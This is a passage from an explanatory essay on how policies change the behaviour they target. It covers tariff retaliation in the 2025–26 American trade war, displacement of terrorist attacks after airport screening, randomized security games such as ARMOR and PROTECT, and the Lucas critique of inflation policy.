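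| | Partner has no tariff | Partner taxes wheat at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Home has no tariff | 0, 0 | −1,000, 600 |
| Home taxes steel at 25% | 600, −1,000 | −400, −400 |

Each country gains 600 by imposing a tariff, whatever the other does, so it is a Nash equilibrium for both to impose one. Each is then 400 worse off than under free trade, which makes this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The economist Harry Johnson showed in *Optimum Tariffs and Retaliation* (1953) that both countries can lose from such a tariff war, but that one can come out ahead if it has much more power over prices than the other. In the example, Home would still come out ahead if the partner's best tariff cost Home less than 600.

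The partner's best tariff on wheat is 25 per cent whether or not Home taxes steel, so a partner that looked only at this year's payoff would already have that tariff. Home's tariff provokes retaliation only if the partner has been holding back, perhaps because the two countries have agreed that each will keep tariffs low only as long as the other does. In the notation used earlier for the two small markets, a partner that sets its own best tariff has r′ = 0, and one that matches Home's tariff point for point has r′ = 1. Home does best with no tariff if the partner matches.

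*Fiscal Limits to Protectionism* (Pujolas and Rossbach, 2026) fits a model of the world economy to the American trade war of 2025. When each trading partner sets the tariff that serves it best, partners raise their tariffs even if the American tariff stays at zero. Compared with the tariffs in force in January 2025, this response does little to deter the United States from raising its own tariffs. Partners that match American tariffs make raising them much more costly for the United States.

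### Estimates for the United States

In *Trade Wars and Trade Talks with Data* (2014), Ralph Ossa quantified Johnson's theory by fitting a model to actual trade flows and calculating the tariffs countries would choose in a trade war. These tariffs averaged about 60 per cent. Recent estimates for the United States are far lower.

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs of at least 10 per cent on imports from almost every country, with higher rates for countries that sell more to the United States than they buy from it. *Making America great again?* (Ignatenko, Lashkaripour and colleagues, 2025) estimated the long-run effects with a model of 194 countries. It compared the announced tariffs with the best tariff the United States could choose if no other country responded. That tariff was the same for every partner, because a country's best rate depends on its overall trade deficit,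 not on its deficit with any one partner.

Their main model treats the economy as a single sector. A second version adds input–output links, meaning that firms use imported goods to make their own. The table gives the change in American welfare, in per cent:

| American tariffs and partners' response | Main model | With input–output links |
|---|---|---|
| Announced tariffs, no response | +1.13 | +0.86 |
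| Best uniform tariff, no response | +1.79 (at 19%) | +2.15 (at 12.5%) |
| Announced tariffs, partners match them | −0.36 | −3.38 |
| Announced tariffs, each partner sets its own best tariff | −0.75 | −5.26 |

The paper's abstract gives 3.38 per cent as the largest loss when partners retaliate optimally, but its detailed results give that figure for matching retaliation and 5.26 per cent for optimal retaliation. The earlier working paper by Ignatenko and colleagues gave 3.8 per cent. In a version with four sectors, the loss from matching retaliation is only 1.02 per cent. Retaliation turns an American gain into a loss in every version, but the size of that loss varies about fifteenfold.

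Pujolas and Rossbach estimate that the best uniform American tariff is 15.7 per cent if no partner responds and 5.6 per cent if every partner matches it. The estimated effects of a 5.6 per cent tariff are identical to those of the American tariffs already in force on 1 January 2025, which averaged 5.5 per cent. The United States therefore seems to have had nothing to gain from raising its tariffs above that level if its partners matched them. When Pujolas and Rossbach start from free trade instead, the best rate against matching partners is close to zero.

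They also calculate the tariff that would raise the most revenue, which falls only from 38 to 32 per cent when trading partners match it. The additional revenue, compared with that from the tariffs of 2016, falls by about a fifth, from $516 billion to $417 billion a year. A government that cares mainly about revenue therefore has much less reason to fear retaliation than one that cares about the country's real income.

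### Why the estimates differ

| | Ignatenko and colleagues | Pujolas and Rossbach |
|---|---|---|
| Best uniform tariff, no response | 19%, or 12.5% with input–output links | 15.7% |
| Best uniform tariff, partners match it | Not calculated | 5.6% |
| Trade elasticity | 4 in the main model | About 2 to 15, depending on the type of goods |
| Use of the revenue | Lower income taxes | Equal payments to households |
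| Overall trade deficit | Changes with tariffs | Fixed |

The figures of 19 and 5.6 per cent differ mostly because the first is for a case in which nobody responds and the second is for one in which everybody does. The figure to compare with 19 per cent is 15.7 per cent, which is modestly lower.

The rest of the gap comes from the models. The trade elasticity measures how much trade falls when it becomes more expensive. In the simplest models the best tariff is the inverse of this number, so an elasticity of 4 would give 25 per cent. Ignatenko and colleagues assume that a tariff also drives some foreign firms out of the market, leaving buyers with less choice. By their formula this lowers the best rate to about 16 per cent for a small country with balanced trade, and America's size and trade deficit raise it to 19. Input–output links lower it again, because many imports contain parts made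 by American workers, and taxing those imports does less to raise demand for American labour. The elasticities may matter less than this suggests, since the best rate in a dispute with a single partner hardly changed when Pujolas and Rossbach set every elasticity to 4. Ignatenko and colleagues also tried assuming a fixed trade deficit and equal payments to households, but they describe the effects on the gain from the announced tariffs, not on the best rate, so it is unclear how much each assumption contributes to the gap.

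Pujolas and Rossbach also tested several explanations for the much larger gap between their results and Ossa's. In disputes with the European Union or China alone, the best American tariff in their model is 9 or 10 per cent if the partner doesn't respond. Lowering the elasticity to the average in Ossa's work raises the best tariff to 19 or 20 per cent, and then removing the input–output links hardly changes it. But when they also ignore changes in trade with countries outside the dispute, the best tariff rises to nearly 42 per cent, and matching retaliation no longer lowers it much.

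They believe this explains much of the difference. If the United States taxes Chinese goods, American importers buy more from Vietnam or Mexico, so American trade with those countries changes too. A calculation that holds that trade at its old level assumes fixed behaviour for everyone except the two countries in dispute. The test is suggestive, but it used Pujolas and Rossbach's model, and its result was still well below 60 per cent.

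Both recent models also describe the long run, when tariffs are permanent and everyone has adjusted. They leave out the cost of moving workers and rebuilding supply chains, and the investment firms delay while they wait to see which tariffs will last. Ignatenko and colleagues therefore regard their estimates of the damage as a lower bound.

### Who retaliated

Other countries did not generally retaliate. Pujolas and Rossbach compiled the tariffs that countries actually put into force. Between January 2025 and January 2026 the average American tariff on imports rose from 5.5 to 19.5 per cent, while the average tariff on American exports rose from 8.5 to 9 per cent.

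These averages weight each tariff by the trade it covers, so a tariff high enough to stop trade has little effect on them. On 12 April 2025, at the height of the escalation between the United States and China, the average tariff on American exports was only 7.9 per cent, yet the estimated cost of retaliation to the United States was $27.8 billion a year, the highest of any date in the study. By January 2026 that estimate had fallen to $13.1 billion, compared with $96.9 billion from America's own tariffs.

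China and Canada were the main countries to retaliate against American tariffs in 2025. Canada imposed counter-tariffs in March and withdrew many of them in September. The European Union drew up a list of American goods to tax but suspended it after reaching a deal that summer, and Japan and South Korea negotiated without retaliating.

Many governments may have held back because retaliation would have recovered only part of their losses. Ignatenko and colleagues estimate that the announced tariffs would reduce welfare in the rest of the world by an average of 0.58 per cent if no country retaliated, and by 0.43 per cent if every country retaliated as well as it could. Retaliation would recover only about a quarter of the loss, or about half in the four-sector version of the model. These estimates also assume that the dispute ends after retaliation. A government that expected Washington to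 answer with still higher tariffs had good reason to do nothing.

The estimates of what retaliation would cost applied only if other countries retaliated, so the fact that they haven't doesn't refute the estimates. But the most alarming figures are for a situation that has not occurred. Whether the United States gained in the absence of retaliation depends largely on how it used the tariff revenue. In Ignatenko and colleagues' main model, the announced tariffs without retaliation raise American welfare by 1.13 per cent if the revenue pays for lower income taxes. The gain disappears if the government gives the revenue back to households instead.

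Pujolas and Rossbach estimate that the tariff changes of 2025 reduced American welfare by about $63 billion a year and brought in about $254 billion more revenue. Their measure of welfare doesn't include any benefit from lower taxes. Following federal budget guidance, they assume that each dollar raised by ordinary taxes wastes another 25 cents. If the new revenue replaced such taxes, it would save about $64 billion, almost exactly the loss.

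### Answering tariffs with export controls

The most effective reply may have been China's export restrictions, which an average of tariffs also leaves out. In April 2025, after Trump announced his tariffs, China restricted exports of seven rare earth elements, which manufacturers need for powerful magnets, and it widened the restrictions in October. According to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026), China mined 60 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and refined 91 per cent. Later in October 2025, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed a one-year truce that paused new tariffs on both sides and deferred the rare-earth restrictions.

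China used tariffs too, and still charges an additional 10 per cent on American goods after suspending a further 24 per cent. But its export controls applied a different kind of pressure. A large buyer can push down the price it pays because sellers depend on its business, and a dominant supplier can harm buyers because they have no other source, at least for a few years. Restricting exports also reduces the supplier's sales and gives its customers a reason to find or build other sources, which American officials have since urged other countries to do. So the controls may work less well the longer China uses them.

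In both models of the trade war, foreign governments can retaliate only with tariffs. A forecaster could have used either model to allow for a response from China and still missed China's actual response, because it wasn't a tariff. The same problem arises when an attacker who is kept out of one target picks another. To predict a response, it helps to look for what would hurt the planner most and the responder least, even if it has little in common with the planner's own action.

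Some of China's export controls were responses to measures other than tariffs. Observers widely saw the earlier controls on gallium, germanium and antimony, introduced in December 2024, as retaliation for American limits on chip exports, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The rare-earth controls are easier to connect with tariffs because of their timing. When the two governments extended their truce in November 2026, China extended its suspension of the controls to the same date, 10 January 2027. But China has kept its general licensing requirements throughout, and might well keep them whatever happens to tariffs.

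### Tariffs as threats

The calculations above treat retaliation as a cost that the planner should have foreseen. Defenders of the tariffs can reply that their purpose was to change other governments' behaviour. A threatened tariff may win concessions without ever taking effect, and a model that compares one permanent tariff with another leaves out this benefit.

Many of the tariffs that the United States proposed in November 2026 have two rates. According to China Money Network's *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (2026), India would pay 17 per cent with a trade agreement and up to 25 per cent without one, while Vietnam would pay 20 per cent or up to 35. If Vietnam believes the threat, it should accept any terms that cost it less than the difference between its two rates.

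Whether the threatened country should believe the threat depends on what the United States would gain by carrying it out. The optimal-tariff argument helps the defenders here, because a uniform tariff of up to about 16 or 19 per cent, on the two estimates, would benefit the United States if nobody retaliated. The threat therefore need not be a bluff. Higher rates are harder to justify. Pujolas and Rossbach estimate that the average tariff on Chinese goods, 42.2 per cent in January 2026, was already so high that lowering it would have increased both American revenue and American welfare. On that estimate, the United States would lose by carrying out a threat to raise it further.

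Such a threat can still be believable if the government wants something other than national income. Pujolas and Rossbach asked what goals could explain the 2025 tariffs, and found that the government acted as if it would accept lower national income in order to harm China. They caution that this result may partly reflect politics or costs that their model leaves out. Even so, a trading partner that has seen the United States impose tariffs at its own expense has some reason to expect it to do so again.

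The threat has produced deals. Daily Sabah's *Major economies push back against new US tariffs* reports that the European Union, South Korea and Taiwan have signed agreements that would broadly cap the new tariffs at 15 per cent. China promised to resume buying American soybeans. It is less clear whether these governments will keep their promises. In November 2026 the American trade representative was still pressing China to meet its commitments on farm purchases and critical minerals, and a former senior official told The National that some in the government thought China had "overpromised and underdelivered".

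A tariff threat also needs a believable promise that the tariff will stay low if the other side complies. The European Union responded to the latest proposals by saying it expected the United States to stick to their deal. The proposed 15 per cent rate reflects that deal, but Foley & Lardner's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) notes that the United States may raise it to 20 per cent if it decides that the Europeans have not done enough. Partners who come to expect new demands after each concession have less reason to make further concessions.

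The president's power to carry out such threats is narrower than it was in 2025. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law he had relied on does not authorise tariffs (EY, 2026). His administration has been rebuilding the tariffs under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which requires an investigation first. In July it imposed one set over forced labour, and on 25 November it proposed another for 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity.

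At the beginning of December, the November tariffs were still proposals. Wiley Rein's *USTR Announces Affirmative Section 301 Determinations And Proposes New Tariffs* (2026) gives 5 January 2027 as the deadline for comments and 25 January as the start of the hearings. For most Chinese goods, the proposal would bring the combined rate under the July and November measures to as much as 20 per cent, or 40 per cent if talks fail. China has said it reserves the right to take unspecified "necessary measures". The truce that holds back its export controls expires fifteen days before the hearings begin.

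## Airport screening and the choice of what to guard

An attacker who can't reach one target may pick another. The best-known case began on 5 January 1973, when American airports introduced metal detectors. Hijackings of flights from American airports, counting failed attempts, fell from 39 in 1969, the worst year, to two in 1973.

Landes (1978), in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking*, reported that the authorities caught every hijacker from 1973 to 1976. According to Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, he also estimated that there would have been between 41 and 67 additional hijackings over those four years if mandatory screening had not begun and the chance of arrest had stayed at its 1972 level. In fact, 11 took place. These figures suggest that screening was very effective at preventing hijackings, but Landes did not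 count other kinds of attack.

### From hijackings to kidnappings

A group that hijacks aircraft for a political cause wants publicity, hostages or concessions, and it can also get these in other ways. In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, the economist Walter Enders compares such groups to firms that economise on scarce resources. A firm spreads its budget so that the last dollar spent on each activity brings the same return. If one activity becomes more expensive, the firm moves money to the others. Metal detectors made hijacking take more resources, so kidnapping became more attractive by comparison.

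Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, tested this idea on quarterly counts of transnational terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988, sorted by type. (An attack is transnational if it involves people or institutions from more than one country.) They used a vector autoregression, which is a set of equations that predicts the number of attacks of each type from the recent numbers of every type. With only two types, hijackings h and kidnappings k, the equations might look like this:

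hₜ = a + b·hₜ₋₁ + c·kₜ₋₁ + d·Dₜ + error

kₜ = a′ + b′·kₜ₋₁ + c′·hₜ₋₁ + d′·Dₜ + error

Here t is the quarter, and D is 0 before the detectors arrived and 1 afterwards. Adding a variable like D to test for the effect of an event is called intervention analysis. If d is −4, b is 0.5 and c is 0, hijackings fall by 4 in the first quarter. Half of each quarter's fall carries over to the next, so hijackings fall by another 2, then another 1, and the total fall approaches 8. Studies of this kind therefore often report both a short-run and a long-run effect. If attackers substitute kidnappings for hijackings, d will be negative and d′ positive.

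Enders and Sandler found that after airports introduced metal detectors, there were fewer hijackings but more kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside. But incidents involving diplomats fell along with hijackings, so some types of attack seem to be complements, which rise and fall together.

They found a similar shift when the United States fortified its embassies, with fewer barricade missions and more assassinations in the long run. In a later paper, *Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99*, Enders and Sandler (2001) explain that attacks on embassies had usually injured nobody, while the assassins killed embassy staff who had left the secure grounds. A count of attacks on embassies would have shown an improvement. Sandler told the NSF, the American science-funding agency, that attacking people instead of facilities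 may have led to fewer recorded incidents but more harm to people.

The two economists conclude that governments should make every type of attack harder at the same time, or reduce attackers' resources, for example by freezing their assets. Using force to reduce those resources is riskier, because a raid can give a group new reasons to attack. After the United States bombed Libya in 1986, terrorist attacks increased in the short run, though the increase was mostly in threats and minor bombings.

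### How good the evidence is

In *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) found more than 20,000 studies of terrorism, but only seven that evaluated a counter-terrorism measure with even moderate rigour. Five of the seven dealt with airport screening. On average, screening was associated with 6.3 fewer hijackings per period and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds, both statistically significant changes. When they combined all the findings on screening, the average was a fall of 0.96, which was not significant.

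The combined figure is a weighted average of findings, not a count of attacks, so it cannot show that screening moved attacks without preventing any. Suppose that screening prevents six hijackings and causes four kidnappings, a net fall of two. If one study reports on the hijackings and two report on the kidnappings, the average of the three findings is a rise of about 0.7. The average depends on how often researchers have studied each kind of attack. Some attacks are also counted more than once, because one study counts assassinations and another, using much the same records, counts all fatal attacks. Lum and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are not independent and that some studies used months where others used quarters, and they describe the pooling as illustrative. Even if the combined figure is taken at face value, its margin of error runs from a fall of 2.9 to a rise of 1.0.

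The US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions website rates airport screening as "Promising", but only for reducing hijackings. According to the site, the pooled studies cover no measures introduced since 2001.

The studies compare the period before the detectors with the period after, so anything else that changed around the same time can distort the result. Dugan and colleagues list two other measures from early 1973. On 3 February the United States and Cuba agreed to return hijackers or put them on trial, and on 5 February the US government required police officers at every passenger checkpoint. Because the three measures came within a month of one another, the researchers had to treat them as one. Enders and Sandler's evidence for a rise in other attacks has a further weakness. Their data include 20 quarters before 1973 and 64 after. If kidnappings became more common during the 1970s for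 reasons unconnected with airports, their estimate of the detectors' effect could include some of that increase.

Of the 826 hijacking attempts between 1947 and 1985 that Dugan and colleagues analysed, they classified only 123 as terrorist. Many of the other hijackers wanted a ransom or a flight to Cuba. After the measures of early 1973, the rate of new attempts by non-terrorists fell by about 63 per cent, a statistically significant drop. Among terrorists it fell by about 47 per cent, but with so few cases the true change could have been anything from a fall of three quarters to a small rise. The researchers' conclusion that the measures had no effect on terrorist hijackings seems stronger than their data can support, since the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

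This weakens the case for substitution but doesn't refute it. Someone who hijacked a plane to get to Cuba had no reason to kidnap a diplomat instead. Terrorists did have a reason, but it is less certain that they gave up hijacking. However, hijackings did fall in Enders and Sandler's data, which were meant to cover only politically motivated attacks. Some attackers probably switched, but it is quite uncertain how many.

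### Guarding at random

A planner with too few guards has to decide where to put them. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) describes current theoretical models in which the government chooses its measures first and terrorists then choose their attacks. This makes the government the leader and the attacker the follower. Researchers call such a model a security game when the leader must choose how to spread limited protection over several targets.

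Suppose a defender has one guard and two targets. An attack is worth 5 to the attacker at the first target and 3 at the second, but nothing if the target is guarded. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains. All past attacks fell on the first target, so the defender posts the guard there permanently and expects to lose nothing. The attacker sees this and attacks the second target, and the defender loses 3. The past attacks were a response to how the defender had been guarding the targets, so they were a poor guide to what the attacker would do once the guarding changed.

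The defender can do better by choosing at random each day, with probability p of guarding the first target. An attack on the first target then gains 5(1 − p) on average, and an attack on the second gains 3p. The attacker will choose whichever is larger, so the defender wants to make the larger one as small as possible. That happens when they are equal:

5(1 − p) = 3p, so p = 5/8

Either attack then gains 1.875 on average.

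| Probability of guarding the first target | Average loss if the first is attacked | Average loss if the second is attacked | Loss when the attacker picks the better target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5/8 | 1.875 | 1.875 | 1.875 |
| 1/2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

An even split does worse than guarding the more valuable target with probability 5/8, because it leaves that target too exposed. With any number of targets, the defender can hold an attacker's average gain from each guarded target to k by guarding a target worth v with probability 1 − k/v. The defender chooses the lowest k that the available guards allow. With one guard and targets worth 5 and 3, k is 1.875. A third target worth 1 would get no guard, because an attacker would gain only 1 from it, compared with an average of 1.875 from either of the others.

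The attacker in this example knows the probabilities but not where the guard is today. That assumption is reasonable for somebody who watches a site for weeks and plans an attack in advance. Random guarding works only if the attacker has to commit to a target before finding out where the guard is. If the attacker can see the guard and strike the other target on the same day, the defender loses 3 on five days out of eight and 5 on the other three, an average of 3.75. It would then be better to guard the first target permanently and lose 3.

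### Checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

In August 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to decide where to put vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport. From November it also scheduled their dog patrols. The police had asked for random schedules. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes how the program works.

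For the checkpoints, the police enter how many are available and the days and hours to cover. The program combines these with the traffic on each road, since a busy checkpoint is less likely to catch anyone, and with estimates of the damage an attacker using each road could do. It also uses a list of the kinds of attacker the police might face, such as smugglers or well-financed terrorists, with a probability for each. Each kind has its own payoffs. The attacker's gain need not equal the police's loss, because an attacker may welcome the publicity even if the attack fails.

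The program uses these inputs to calculate the probability that the police should assign to each combination of checkpoints. It looks for the probabilities that give the police the best average result, assuming that each type of attacker will learn those probabilities and then choose its own best option. This assumption makes the forecast response-inclusive.

The calculation can be very large. For the dog patrols there were 784 possible assignments, eight terminals and at least four kinds of attacker. Earlier methods combined the four kinds into one attacker with a separate plan for each, which gives 8⁴, or 4,096, combinations. ARMOR's algorithm, DOBSS, handles each kind separately, so it has only 32 choices of terminal to consider, eight for each kind. On a week of real patrol data, DOBSS solved the problem in under 80 seconds, while the older method it was tested against could not solve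 cases with more than two kinds of attacker in 20 minutes.

The program then draws each schedule at random. In one illustration by Pita and colleagues, the police have two checkpoints to place at three locations, A, B and C, and C is much less valuable than the other two. The program might choose A and B 70 per cent of the time, and each of the other two pairs 15 per cent. A and B would then each have a checkpoint 85 per cent of the time, and C 30 per cent. Officers can override the schedule when they have information that the program lacks. But if they rule out C, the checkpoints will be at A and B every time, and anyone watching can learn that C is unguarded. The program warns officers when they force an unlikely choice or forbid a likely one.

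Pita and colleagues compared ARMOR's schedules with schedules that gave every location the same chance of being guarded. In one test with a single checkpoint, the police scored −1.72 with ARMOR and −2.11 with equal chances. In another, three dog teams scheduled by ARMOR did better than six assigned with equal chances. The scores come from the same model that ARMOR optimizes, so ARMOR could not have lost to equal chances with the same resources. The tests show that weighting the locations matters a good deal if the model is right, but they can't show whether real attackers have the payoffs that the model gives them.

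The evidence from the airport is informal. The police were pleased with the system. They had previously alternated between checkpoints, which an observer could have learned to predict, and they now spent less time on scheduling. They also made several arrests at ARMOR's checkpoints, typically of people bringing weapons into the airport by car, but nobody knows how many they would have made under the old system. Arrest counts are also hard to interpret because successful deterrence reduces them. Attacks on airports are so rare that a year or two without one is very weak evidence that the system works.

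### Attackers who make mistakes

ARMOR assumes that each attacker always picks the best target. The United States Coast Guard dropped this assumption in PROTECT, a system that has scheduled its patrols in the port of Boston since April 2011. An, Shieh and colleagues (2012), in *PROTECT*, believe it was the first system in practical use to model the attacker with quantal response. In this model, people are more likely to choose an option the better it is, but they sometimes choose a worse one. In the usual version, the probability of choosing option i is

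e^(λUᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(λUⱼ)

where Uᵢ is the value of option i to the attacker, the sum runs over all the options, and λ measures how accurately the attacker chooses. When λ is 0 the attacker picks at random, and as λ grows the attacker comes closer to always picking the best option. Level-k players are imperfect too, but they don't make random errors of this kind.

Mistakes matter because the best plan against a perfect follower often leaves that follower indifferent. In the small commitment game from the opening section, the leader's best plan was to play T two thirds of the time, which earns it 3.67 if the indifferent follower chooses R but only 1.67 if the follower chooses L. Under quantal response an indifferent follower chooses each half the time, so the leader can expect 2.67. Against a follower with λ = 4, the leader does best to play T about 41 per cent of the time. The follower then clearly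 does better with R and chooses it about 96 per cent of the time. This gives the leader about 3.32 on average, which is less than 3.67 but more than the 2.67 it could expect from the original plan against the same follower.

This argument doesn't quite fit PROTECT, because its designers assumed, for simplicity, that whatever the attacker gains, the defender loses. In such a game, the defender's safest plan limits the loss whatever the attacker does. If the guard is at the first of the two targets 5/8 of the time, the expected loss is 1.875 whichever target is attacked, so an attacker who makes mistakes can do no more harm than one who doesn't. A defender who plans for mistakes may do slightly better on average but takes a risk. If λ is 1, the defender does best by guarding the first target with a probability of about 0.66, which reduces the expected loss to 1.86. But an attacker who makes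 no mistakes could then inflict an expected loss of 1.98.

The better reason for the change is that the model can be wrong in other ways. The values assigned to targets may be inaccurate, attackers may misread the pattern of patrols, and boat crews may not follow the schedule exactly. An and colleagues simulated all three problems and report that schedules based on quantal response held up significantly better than those that assumed a perfect attacker. But attacks on American ports are too rare for anyone to estimate λ from them.

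PROTECT's other inputs resemble ARMOR's. A company of risk analysts estimated the economic damage and loss of life that an attack on each target in the port would cause. The defender's payoff when a patrol covers a target is

A·R + (1 − A)·P

where A is the probability that the patrol stops the attack, R is the payoff if it does and P is the payoff if it doesn't. With A = 0.5, R = 150 and P = −50, the result is 50. Longer inspections have a higher A but leave less time to visit other places.

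The designers first tried letting patrols travel between any two targets. This would have required travel times for hundreds of pairs, and the Coast Guard thought assigning such detailed routes would be micromanaging its crews. The designers then grouped nearby targets into areas. A patrol leaves its base, visits some of the areas and returns within a time limit. To keep the number of possible patrols manageable, the program treats two patrols as the same if they do the same things in a different order, and discards any patrol that is worse than another.

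The Coast Guard tested its system more thoroughly than the Los Angeles police did. It compared PROTECT's schedules with schedules drawn up by people, and a team playing attackers studied the patrols before and after the switch to PROTECT. Such a team can judge whether patrols have become harder to predict or more intimidating, but not how a real group would respond or whether it would move to another port. According to *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard* (2013), the Coast Guard judged the Boston deployment a success. It later extended the system to Los Angeles and Long Beach, as The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles* reports.

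### Whether guarding only moves the attacks

If every attacker kept out of one place goes to another, guarding a single place achieves little. Criminologists call this movement displacement, and they have looked for it in burglary, car theft and street crime, where there are far more incidents to study than in terrorism. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks, lighting and cameras in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009). They found displacement in 26 per cent of the 574 observations of other places, times, targets or types of crime. In 27 per cent they found the opposite, a fall in crime that the measures did not directly target, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison of the amounts, displacement to other places was usually smaller than the reduction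 in crime at the protected place.

In *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?* (2006), David Weisburd and colleagues studied police crackdowns on prostitution and drug dealing in two parts of Jersey City and found no sign that the crime had moved to neighbouring blocks, where it seemed, if anything, to fall. Offenders said moving was difficult and risky because they would have to leave familiar territory and might run into rivals.

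The security game can represent this by giving the attacker the option of not attacking. In the example with two targets, suppose the attacker has an alternative worth 2. With random guarding, an attack gains only 1.875, so the attacker stays away and the defender loses nothing. If the guard is always at the first target, the attacker will attack the second and gain 3. In one of Pita and colleagues' simulations, a second checkpoint was enough to deter the weaker of two kinds of attacker.

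Hijacking shows signs of diffusion too. Dugan and colleagues found that the rate of new attempts on flights from other countries fell by nearly half after the measures of early 1973. It should have risen if American screening had merely driven hijackers to foreign airports. Part of the fall was probably due to other countries installing their own detectors. Part may have been due to reduced imitation, since the researchers also found that several successful hijackings in quick succession led to more attempts. They cite an earlier estimate that each successful hijacking for ransom in the United States led to two further attempts on average. Stopping one hijacker could therefore discourage others, even those who had never faced screening.

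The criminological reviews are good evidence that displacement is not always complete, but weaker evidence about terrorism. Evaluators usually look for displaced crime in nearby streets and may miss it elsewhere. A burglar may give up when the houses he knows get better locks, but an organised group with money and a cause has more alternatives and more reason to look for them.

The benefit of a security measure depends on how much harm the displaced attacks do as well as how many there are. If a third of the attacks that a measure prevents reappear elsewhere and each does twice the harm, the measure still avoids a third of the original harm, but if half reappear, it avoids none. The kinds of attack that the United States prevented by fortifying its embassies had seldom injured anyone, so even a few additional assassinations could have outweighed the benefit.

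## Inflation policy and the Lucas critique

The record of past attacks misled the defender with one guard because it depended on where the guard had stood. Figures on inflation and unemployment can mislead a government in the same way, because they depend on the policies people expected when they agreed on wages and prices.

### The trade-off of the 1960s

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips published a study showing that British wages had risen faster when unemployment was low. Two years later Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow drew a curve showing a similar relationship between unemployment and inflation in America. Many economists came to believe that a government could choose lower unemployment if it accepted higher inflation. For some years the American economy followed this pattern, with unemployment falling from 6.7 to 3.5 per cent between 1961 and 1969 while inflation rose from 1.0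 to 5.5 per cent. In 1975, however, unemployment was 8.5 per cent and inflation 9.1 per cent, although the curve implied that inflation would be low when unemployment was high.

Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had warned in the late 1960s that permanently higher inflation would not permanently reduce unemployment. In their view, firms and workers have some rate of inflation in mind when they agree on wages and prices, and unemployment falls only if inflation turns out higher than that. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, write the relation as

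u = u* + λ(πᵉ − π)

where u is unemployment, π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expect. The natural rate, u*, is the unemployment that results when they expect correctly.

Take u* = 6 and λ = ½, and suppose that people have come to expect inflation of 2 per cent. In years when inflation happens to be 1, 2 and 3 per cent, unemployment is 6.5, 6 and 5.5 per cent. An economist who fits a line to these years gets

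u = 7 − ½π

and the fit is perfect. A government that wants unemployment of 4 per cent concludes that it needs inflation of 6 per cent. In the first year this works. Once people expect 6 per cent, unemployment goes back to 6 and the line becomes u = 9 − ½π. Bringing inflation down to 2 per cent would now raise unemployment to 8 until expectations fell.

Expectations alone probably can't explain 1975. In this equation, unemployment is above the natural rate only when inflation is lower than people expected, and few people in the early 1970s expected 9 per cent. Oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, and many economists who used the older models blamed such shocks.

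### Lucas's argument

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, turned the case of the shifting curve into an objection to the way economists evaluated policies in general. Their models had the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

Here y describes the state of the economy, x represents policy and other outside influences, and ε represents random shocks. The numbers in θ describe how households and firms behave, for example how much of an extra dollar they spend. Economists estimated θ from past data, then evaluated a policy by putting the new values of x into the equation and keeping the old θ. They thus assumed that a new policy could change people's actions but not the rules by which people chose them.

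Lucas argued that the numbers in θ come from decision rules that are best for the people who follow them, given what they expect. Those expectations depend partly on how the government behaves, so θ will change if the government starts to behave differently. A forecaster therefore needs to know how θ depends on the government's rule g, written θ(g), but data from a single rule give θ only for that rule. In the literature on causal games, a new rule that people know about is called a pre-policy intervention.

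The objection would hold even if economists had measured θ perfectly, because it concerns how the true θ changes when policy does. A model can also be open to this objection and still forecast well. Lucas granted that the large models predicted the next few quarters well, partly because their users kept correcting them for recent errors. He noted that the fitted Phillips curves had roughly predicted the start of the inflation of his day, but not the later shift in the curve.

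To work out θ(g), a forecaster has to assume something about how people form expectations. Lucas used rational expectations, an assumption John Muth introduced in 1961 that the probabilities people act on are the true ones. Under it, people can still be wrong in any particular year, but they don't make systematic errors that their information would have let them avoid. This assumption is strong, and most players in the guessing game did not meet it. But the objection to a fixed θ only requires people's expectations to change somewhat when policy changes.

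The slope of the curve can change as well as its position. In Lucas's own model, sellers see the prices of their own goods rise but can't tell whether all prices are rising. They produce more only to the extent that they think the relative price of their goods has risen. If τ² is the variance of relative prices and σ² that of the general price level, sellers attribute a share τ² / (σ² + τ²) of an unexpected rise to relative prices. If the variances are equal, the share is a half. If a government's attempts to exploit the curve make the general price level more erratic, raising σ² to three times τ², the share falls to a quarter. Each percentage point of unexpected inflation then raises output by only half as much as before.

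### A tax credit that works better than forecast

Ignoring how people respond to a policy can also make its effect look smaller than it is. Governments sometimes offer firms a temporary tax credit for buying equipment, hoping they will buy it during a recession instead of later. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such credits by treating each tax change as permanent, and Lucas examined their estimates.

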